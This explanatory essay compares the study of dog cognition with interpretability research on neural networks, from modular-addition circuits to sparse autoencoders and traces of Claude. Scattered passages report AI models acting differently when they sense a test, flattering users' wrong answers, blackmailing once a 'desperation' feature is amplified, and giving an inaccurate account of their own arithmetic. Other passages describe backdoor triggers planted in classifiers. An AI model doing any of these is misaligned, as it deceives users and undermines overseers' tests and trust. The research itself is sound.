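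These experiments allow good predictions about particular dogs and rule out some explanations of what the dogs are doing, but they reveal very little about the mechanism. *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024) reports that five gifted dogs still knew between three and nine of twelve toy names after two years, but notes that little is known about how such dogs learn so many words. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* (2026) reports that most dogs never learn so many. An owner can therefore teach a gifted dog hundreds of words without knowing how the dog learns them or why the same games would teach another dog almost nothing.

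### Following a pointing hand

Many dogs can find hidden food by following a pointing finger. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible reasons. Dogs may understand that the person is telling them something, or they may have learned that human hands often lead to food. A third possibility is that dogs take pointing as an order. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) asked 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees to fetch objects that weren't food, and concluded that only the dogs understood the request.

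Young children follow a point only if the person first makes it clear that the message is for them, for example by making eye contact. If dogs also treat pointing as a message, the same signals should help them. *ManyDogs 1* (2023) tested this at 20 sites in eight countries. An experimenter hid a treat under one of two cups and pointed to the correct cup for two seconds. In half the trials, the experimenter first looked at the dog, called its name and said "look!" In the others, the experimenter looked down and coughed.

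In a pilot study, 61 dogs chose the cup a person pointed to 60% of the time when the person made eye contact and 53% of the time without it. In the full study of 455 dogs, the figures were 53% and 52%, when guessing would give 50%. The effect of eye contact had disappeared, along with most of the dogs' tendency to follow pointing.

Before the experiment, the researchers said that equal scores in the two conditions could suggest a learned link between hands and food. But if dogs barely follow a gesture, the results are weak evidence about why they follow it. The type of gesture may explain the weak response. The experimenters knelt and pointed across their bodies, and the ManyDogs Project's *ManyDogs Newsletter 1* (2024) notes that dogs do not respond equally to every way of pointing. Unintentional cueing, as with Clever Hans, was also a concern because at eight sites some of the people holding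 the dogs had seen where the treat was, but the dogs did no better at those sites.

Dogs did follow pointing in a newer five-country study, *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (2026). They chose correctly 76% of the time in Germany, 70% in Mongolia and 67% in Madagascar. The results for Vanuatu and Peru could have been due to chance, although only eight dogs in Peru completed the test. Experience with people may explain some of the variation, since shelter dogs did relatively badly in several studies cited in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* (2025).

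After more than twenty years of research, scientists can't reliably predict when a dog will follow a pointing hand, and knowing the same dog's earlier choices doesn't help much. In *ManyDogs 1*, a dog's score on the odd-numbered trials barely predicted its score on the even-numbered ones.

### Brain scans of awake dogs

Functional MRI can show only roughly what happens in a dog's brain between a signal and the response, because it measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of individual nerve cells. The dog also has to keep its head still. Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2012), in *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs*, trained two dogs to do this without sedation or straps. One hand signal meant food was coming and another meant it wasn't. In both dogs, the food signal produced more activity in the caudate, a region that also responds to expected rewards in other species. This helps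 to locate one step in the mechanism, but it doesn't explain how the dogs told the signals apart.

Andics and colleagues (2016), in *Neural mechanisms for lexical processing in dogs*, scanned dogs' brains while playing them recordings of praise words and neutral words, each in both a praising and a neutral tone. The reward regions responded more strongly only when both the word and the tone were praise. A trainer who watches a dog wag its tail at "good boy" can't tell whether it is responding to the words or the tone, but the scans are evidence against the common belief that dogs react only to tone of voice.

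In the same paper, Andics and colleagues also reported that dogs process meaningful words mainly on the left side of the brain, as people do. According to a correction on the TIB AV-Portal, a library of scientific videos, they announced in April 2017 that they had accidentally swapped left and right, so this finding was backwards. They maintained that their main conclusions still stood. Discover's *Dogs Don't Process Language With Their Left Brains, After All* disagreed, because the original paper had emphasized the similarity to humans. The swap doesn't affect the result about reward.

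The scanner can also miss differences that must exist. For *Awake fMRI Reveals Brain Regions for Novel Word Detection in Dogs*, Prichard, Cook and colleagues (2018) taught 12 dogs to fetch two objects by name. If a dog responds differently to two words, something in its brain must distinguish them. Yet only some of the dogs had brain areas where the researchers could distinguish the two words from the scans.

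*Through a Dog's Eyes* (Phillips, Gillette and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to work out what two dogs were watching from their brain activity. Each dog watched 90 minutes of video in a scanner, and a machine-learning program learned to match the scans to the content. It identified actions, such as sniffing or eating, correctly 75% to 88% of the time, but failed to identify objects, such as a person or a car. With human viewers, it could identify both actions and objects. Gregory Berns, who led the work, said in Emory University's *Decoding canine cognition* (2022) that the method could reconstruct what a dog was looking at "to at least a limited degree".

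Decoding of this kind is a form of prediction, which shows that a dog's brain activity carries information about actions, but not whether or how the dog uses it. The same problem arose with the brightness-tuned transistors in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. Videos may also be a poor substitute for real life. *Using Live and Video Stimuli to Localize Face and Object Processing Regions* (Gillette, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) found that an area of the dog's brain that responds to faces seemed to respond more strongly to live actors than to films of them.

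### What it is like to be a dog

Lucky's remark that a dog's world is "unknowable to us" could mean that nobody can explain how a dog finds its way around, or that nobody can know what the world is like for the dog. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the classic argument for the second claim in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their cries. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in the dark, but this only shows what living like a bat would be like for a person. Nagel argued that science is poorly suited to explaining experience, because experience always belongs to a particular point of view and science explains things by moving away from any such view.

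Biologists can explain what bats do even if Nagel's argument is right. By the early 1940s, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos had shown that bats flew into wires if their ears or mouths were covered, which is how biologists know that bats navigate by echoes. In 2005, the psychologists Peter Hepper and Deborah Wells found that trained dogs could tell which way a person had walked from five footprints, but not from three. The dogs were probably comparing how strong the scent was in each print. A person can understand that explanation without knowing what the trail smells like to a dog.

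Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, thought Nagel exaggerated how much would remain mysterious after a full account of what an animal can detect and do. Even if Nagel is right, his argument gives no reason to think that a dog's behaviour is beyond explanation. The same goes for a neural network, whether or not it has experiences.

### Clever Hans in neural networks

Computer scientists now use the name "Clever Hans" for programs that get the right answer from the wrong cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two programs that recognised horses about equally well in a standard collection of photographs. They made heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to each answer. The maps highlighted the horse for a deep neural network, but for an older type of image classifier they highlighted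 the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then produced the cue themselves, as Pfungst had done. The older program no longer recognised the horse when they deleted the text, and it labelled a sports car as a horse when they pasted the text onto a picture of one. The problem had not shown up in the ordinary accuracy test because the test photographs contained the same text as the training photographs.

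Deep networks can have the same fault. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained one to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well partly by recognising the hospital. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the sick patient the higher score 93% of the time in the systems it had trained on, but only 82% in a third hospital system.

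Behavioural experiments can also measure which of two legitimate cues a network relies on. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, people went by shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22% of the time. They then retrained the network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, and its figure rose to 81%. They had learned enough to predict the network's mistakes and change its behaviour without examining its neurons.

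Language models resemble Hans even more closely, because the questioner can give away the expected answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots were more likely to answer a factual question wrongly if the user first suggested a wrong answer. A person who asks only questions they already know the answers to, and hints at those answers, may greatly overestimate what the chatbot knows.

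### What behavioural tests can miss

Psychologists often use timing to tell apart two methods that would give the same answers. A child who takes longer to add 9 than to add 2, for instance, is probably counting. Timing doesn't help with an ordinary image classifier, because it carries out the same number of steps for every picture. Errors may still distinguish the two methods, but only if the researcher thinks of a case where they would give different answers. Pfungst, for example, thought to test Hans with blinders because he already suspected that the horse was using his eyes.

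A network can also behave in ways that no reasonable set of tests will reveal. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a network to read road signs normally, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. Tests on ordinary signs would not have revealed the problem. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone can add a hidden trigger to any classifier so that nobody who can only run it will find, in a feasible amount of time, a single input on which it differs from the original. The hidden mechanism still has to be somewhere in the program, so this limit applies to studying behaviour and not necessarily to looking inside.

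Behaviour may also depend on whether anyone is watching. Using a hidden camera, Josep Call and colleagues (2003) found that dogs took forbidden food more often when the person in the room had closed eyes or a turned back. With language models, however, the test itself can reveal that someone is watching. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real use. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, more tests of the same kind will only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion about its behaviour in real use.

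## Small networks that have been worked out in full

Behavioural tests can miss a mechanism that can be read from the weights. Researchers have worked out the mechanisms of a few small networks almost completely. The best known of these networks does a simple kind of addition.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Given 100 and 50, it should answer 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network had 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 weights.

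The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They split these patterns into separate frequencies and found that only five mattered. From this they worked out the method:

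1. The network turns each input into a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.
2. It combines the two points using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine. This gives the point for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), adds up the scores for the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

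For a = 100 and b = 50, the answer c = 37 gives a + b − c = 113. The angle is then 2πk, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum. This holds at all five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so the total is 5 if they count equally. For c = 38, the five cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is −2.0. With only one frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14 alone, c = 45 scores 0.998, but its total over all five frequencies is only 1.4.

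A formula can fit a network's answers without describing how it gets them, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by ablation, or switching parts off. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except those five frequencies reduced it by 70%. They also found 433 neurons that closely followed a wave formula with a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formulas' values raised the error by only 3%, and the network still gave the right answers.

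Using this explanation, Nanda and colleagues also found that the circle method had been developing since about the 1,400th pass, long before the network's test scores on new pairs improved. The scores rose suddenly when training, which also penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

Even this explanation is not quite complete. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the scores. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger networks would need automated methods.

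The right mathematical concept can matter more than the amount of work. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed much harder to read, because their activations contained waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of waves. On a clock with seven hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. The difficulty came from the researchers' tools and disappeared when they used better ones.

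### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours. They concluded that some used the method above, which they called the Clock, and others used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza method also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 8 + 5 all give one o'clock. The midpoints of these three pairs lie on a line through the centre, from half past twelve to half past six. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4 or 9 and 3, because their midpoints are all at the centre.

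Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a real network. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 33% of the sums right and always failed when the two inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles, which fail at different distances, it got 91% right. The formula for the Pizza method explained 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

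The method a network seemed to learn depended on its width and on how much it used attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for future work.

The two methods may be less different than they seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group instead of one by one. Across 703 trained networks, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks had almost the same internal geometry. Even Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network contained the disc of midpoints that was supposed to identify a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the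 Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly proposes one general method behind networks that had seemed to differ.

Both sides agree about the circles and the small number of frequencies but disagree about how the network combines the two points. Researchers were still revising the account of a network that adds two numbers almost three years after the first explanation, but they could test each other's claims on the same network.

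### Several explanations of one network

Different networks can do the same task in different ways, much as crabs produce the same stomach rhythm from neural circuits with different settings. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Researchers can find such differences by looking inside each network. It is more worrying if several incompatible explanations of a single network all pass the tests.

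In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in a network they trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation passed if one could consistently read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or".

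There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to changes just as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

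Most of this ambiguity seems to come from a fault in the criteria rather than a limit in principle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both have one part. But switching off A in the full network doesn't change the output, as it would if the network relied on A alone. A test that includes switching off single parts leaves only the correct explanation, which is that either part can produce the output without the other.

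Méloux and colleagues studied a network that had only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an interpretation had to match only a few activations to meet the criteria. Logic gates are also a rough description of a network that calculates with continuous numbers. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out.

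They doubt that stricter criteria will always lead to a single explanation, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. That kind of ambiguity would do little harm, because if two explanations agreed about the effect of every possible change to a network, an engineer could safely use either.

The problem persists in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can contain several circuits for the same task that share few connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in real language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when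 it was high. Two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and substituting activations from other inputs, also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Researchers therefore can't treat a circuit as established until it has passed more than one kind of test.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

One way to compare explanations of a network is by how much they help prove about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running them all, but an explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

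The networks copy whichever number gets the most attention. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to reduce the number of cases their proof had to check. For example, they showed that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on inputs that mix them. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation of the network leaves out.

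They tried 102 kinds of proof. The table gives four of them, with averages over all the networks.

| Kind of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | about 2 million | 35% |

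The networks that Gross and colleagues studied were right 99.9% of the time. A proof that guarantees only 70% accuracy is one that can't rule out an error rate as high as 30%. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the network more closely. An explanation therefore scores well by this method if it is both short and faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method can assess explanations however researchers found them.

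The guarantees are weak because the explanation does not cover small irregularities in the weights. The errors these cause largely cancel out in practice, but unless a proof can show why, it has to allow for them all adding up, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel. If so, short proofs about networks face a lasting limit, although people could still know the main steps of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

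Researchers have since written such proofs for modular addition and some related tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees, but people still have to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a more automated approach, which uses verification software to find circuits that provably match a network across a range of inputs. The software doesn't yet work on the most advanced models, but it is improving quickly.

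### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

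Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error low. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which gives the right closing mark.

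Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation because nobody had seen the failure before it was predicted.

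Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models allowed both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes this as still a challenge.

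Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, though they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They have trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one in the sparse model, and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

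The small circuits may not always be what the full model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on LessWrong, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It also applied the same method of removing parts to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 parts were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, although a good model of English would not follow this pattern. In other circuits, some parts changed roles once the rest of the model was removed. One part responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the full model.

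The replication set the removed parts to zero. Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the method of extracting circuits than against sparse training. They also show that a search for the smallest circuit can easily produce one that the model does not use.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They switched off one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. By their strictest test, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in another sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary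 models.

Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still had no reliable short rule, even in a model built to be readable. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. However, a weight without a simple rule of its own may still belong to a group that has one, just as the neurons in the addition networks were easier to understand in groups.

### From small networks to large ones

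The addition network learned to use circles through training, without a programmer specifying them. People now understand its method well enough to replace most of its neurons with formulas, which shows that at least some of what training produces can be understood.

Whether the same will work for large models is much less clear. Unlike most of what a language model learns, addition on a clock follows one short rule, and mathematicians had known the trigonometry for centuries before anyone found it in a network. The researchers also chose tasks they expected to be able to explain, so their success rate is weak evidence that the typical behaviour of a large model can be explained.

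The amount of work is a practical limit. If a large model had a million behaviours as simple as closing a quotation, one person working out one circuit per working day would need about 4,000 years. Automation could remove that obstacle, as it has for other slow analyses, but only if the programs can distinguish the circuits a model actually uses from convincing false ones. Small networks are useful because researchers can check a new method against a mechanism they already know. Neuroscientists could do this only by testing their methods on a computer chip.

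Automation would not help if the explanations were too complicated. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Studying addition can't settle whether this is true, because we can't learn from a network with a single rule how thousands of rules and exceptions would share the same neurons.

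## Attempts to explain large language models

Researchers first found unrelated concepts sharing a neuron in image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

Language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a very small language model from 0 to 14 on how well a person could say what each one responded to. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the person couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The Hindustan Times reports that the project interpreted only 1.7% of them.

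### Three features in two neurons

Most researchers came to explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers misread the evidence.

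Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent whether a text is in French, whether it is about law and whether it is about chess. It could use these activations:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| About law | 0 | 1 |
| About chess | 1 | 1 |

A network can represent three features with only two neurons. For example, French text might activate the first neuron, legal text the second, and text about chess both. The first neuron then responds to two unrelated features, French and chess, and only the two activations together show which one is present. But a French text about law would also activate both neurons, and the network would mistake it for a text about chess. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that shared neurons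 in this way when most features were absent from most inputs.

Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which makes such mistakes less serious. Each feature can be a pattern across many neurons, and a layer can have far more patterns than neurons with only a slight overlap between any two.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this sharing. Researchers train it to rewrite a network's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. If x and y are the activations of the two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could calculate:

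- French = x − y
- law = y − x
- chess = x + y − 1

The autoencoder turns any negative result into zero. For a text about chess, x and y are both 1, so the three results are 0, 0 and 1. For a French text, the results are 1, 0 and 0. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activations by adding up the patterns of the active features. These patterns are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for law and (1, 1) for chess.

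Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training adjusts its weights to make this total as small as possible:

error in the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the feature values

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty on active features. The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (1, 1) perfectly with two features, "French" and "law", or with one, "chess". If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the two features and 0.1 for the single feature, so training favours a separate feature for chess. Training produces a numbered list of features without names. A person or another language model then names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

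### What sparse autoencoders found and missed

Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of their small model into more than 4,000 features, and the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in several languages. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum, the chatbot described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's output and did not merely correlate with mentions of the bridge.

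But the dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's 2024 remark that a large fraction of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Olah was referring to features so rare that extracting them would take an impractical amount of computation. Word frequencies suggest how quickly the computation needed could grow. The thousandth most common word in a language is very roughly a thousand times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow the same pattern, a dictionary ten times larger will only reach concepts ten times rarer.

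Sparse autoencoders also lose information. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the real activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as it had after the first 10% of its training (Bushnaq, Braun et al., *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). The features left out much of what GPT-4 had learned, though less than 90% of it, because a model learns most in the early part of its training.

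In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical failure. They wanted to detect chatbot requests with a harmful purpose, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. A detector that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did worse than the probe, which was nearly perfect. The features were supposed to be meaningful concepts, which should have given that detector an advantage on unfamiliar requests. After this and other disappointing experiments, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

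The failure was a bad sign for sparse autoencoders but not for understanding networks in general. The probe worked because the model represents harmful intent in a form that a single weighted sum can detect, so in this respect the model was easier to understand than its autoencoder made it seem.

Probes can detect only what researchers have thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder may turn up a feature nobody was looking for. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, gave an example in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had found representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggesting that it could tell when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. An odd feature can suggest a useful hypothesis even if the dictionary is incomplete, because researchers then test the hypothesis by other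 means.

Later comparisons were also unfavorable to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried tasks that had seemed to suit the method, such as finding mistakes in a dataset, and got similar results without it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real models, autoencoders with some parts left random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

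That last result means that the network may not use a feature even if its label is sensible. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with transistors that seemed tuned to brightness. The labels can also be wrong. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points could share only about 30% of their features. If those features were the network's own parts, they shouldn't depend so much on the starting point.

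### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A dictionary of features lists a model's parts, but explaining the model also requires showing how those parts produce an answer. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent months tracing one small ability of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it gives the right letter on multiple-choice questions once it has worked out which answer is right.

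Lieberum and colleagues found a small set of components that mattered for answering multiple-choice questions, including some of the model's attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some of these heads seemed to identify an answer by its place in the list, such as "third item". This explained much of what happened when the answers were labelled A, B, C and D, but it was only partly right when the researchers replaced those labels with random letters. Their tools worked on a large model, but months of work produced an incomplete account of a step that most people would consider trivial.

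Anthropic automated much of this work in 2025. Jack Lindsey and colleagues described the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons. The transcoder uses its features to calculate what the neurons would pass on to later layers, so researchers can work out how much each feature raises or lowers another. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, rewrites the activations at one place in the model.

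They gave the model an unfinished sentence that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer is Austin, and the trace showed these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features for saying "Austin".
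4. A weaker path also led directly from Dallas to Austin, without going through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised "Austin" as the reply to this sentence would not have done that. The experiment is good evidence that the model combines two facts to get its answer.

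Other traces were more surprising. Inc. Russia reported that when Claude writes poetry, it picks rhyming words in advance and then builds the line towards them. When Claude adds numbers, one path in the model estimates the total while another works out the exact last digit. Asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which was plausible but did not match how it had reached the answer.

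Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often chose short, simple prompts, and they judged for themselves which accounts were satisfying. Interpreting the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. Even a successful trace covers only part of the computation. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. It also corrects for the transcoder's errors by adding terms that nobody can interpret.

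The names of the features in a trace can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green things and made words for green more likely. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the colour codes that programmers use. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

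Anthropic then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.46 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.36 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features each one connects to. The groups were deliberately difficult, but researchers also have to choose between similar-looking features when they look for the cause of bad behaviour. In one test, strengthening a feature related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, while strengthening similar-looking features did not.

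### Going back to neurons and weights

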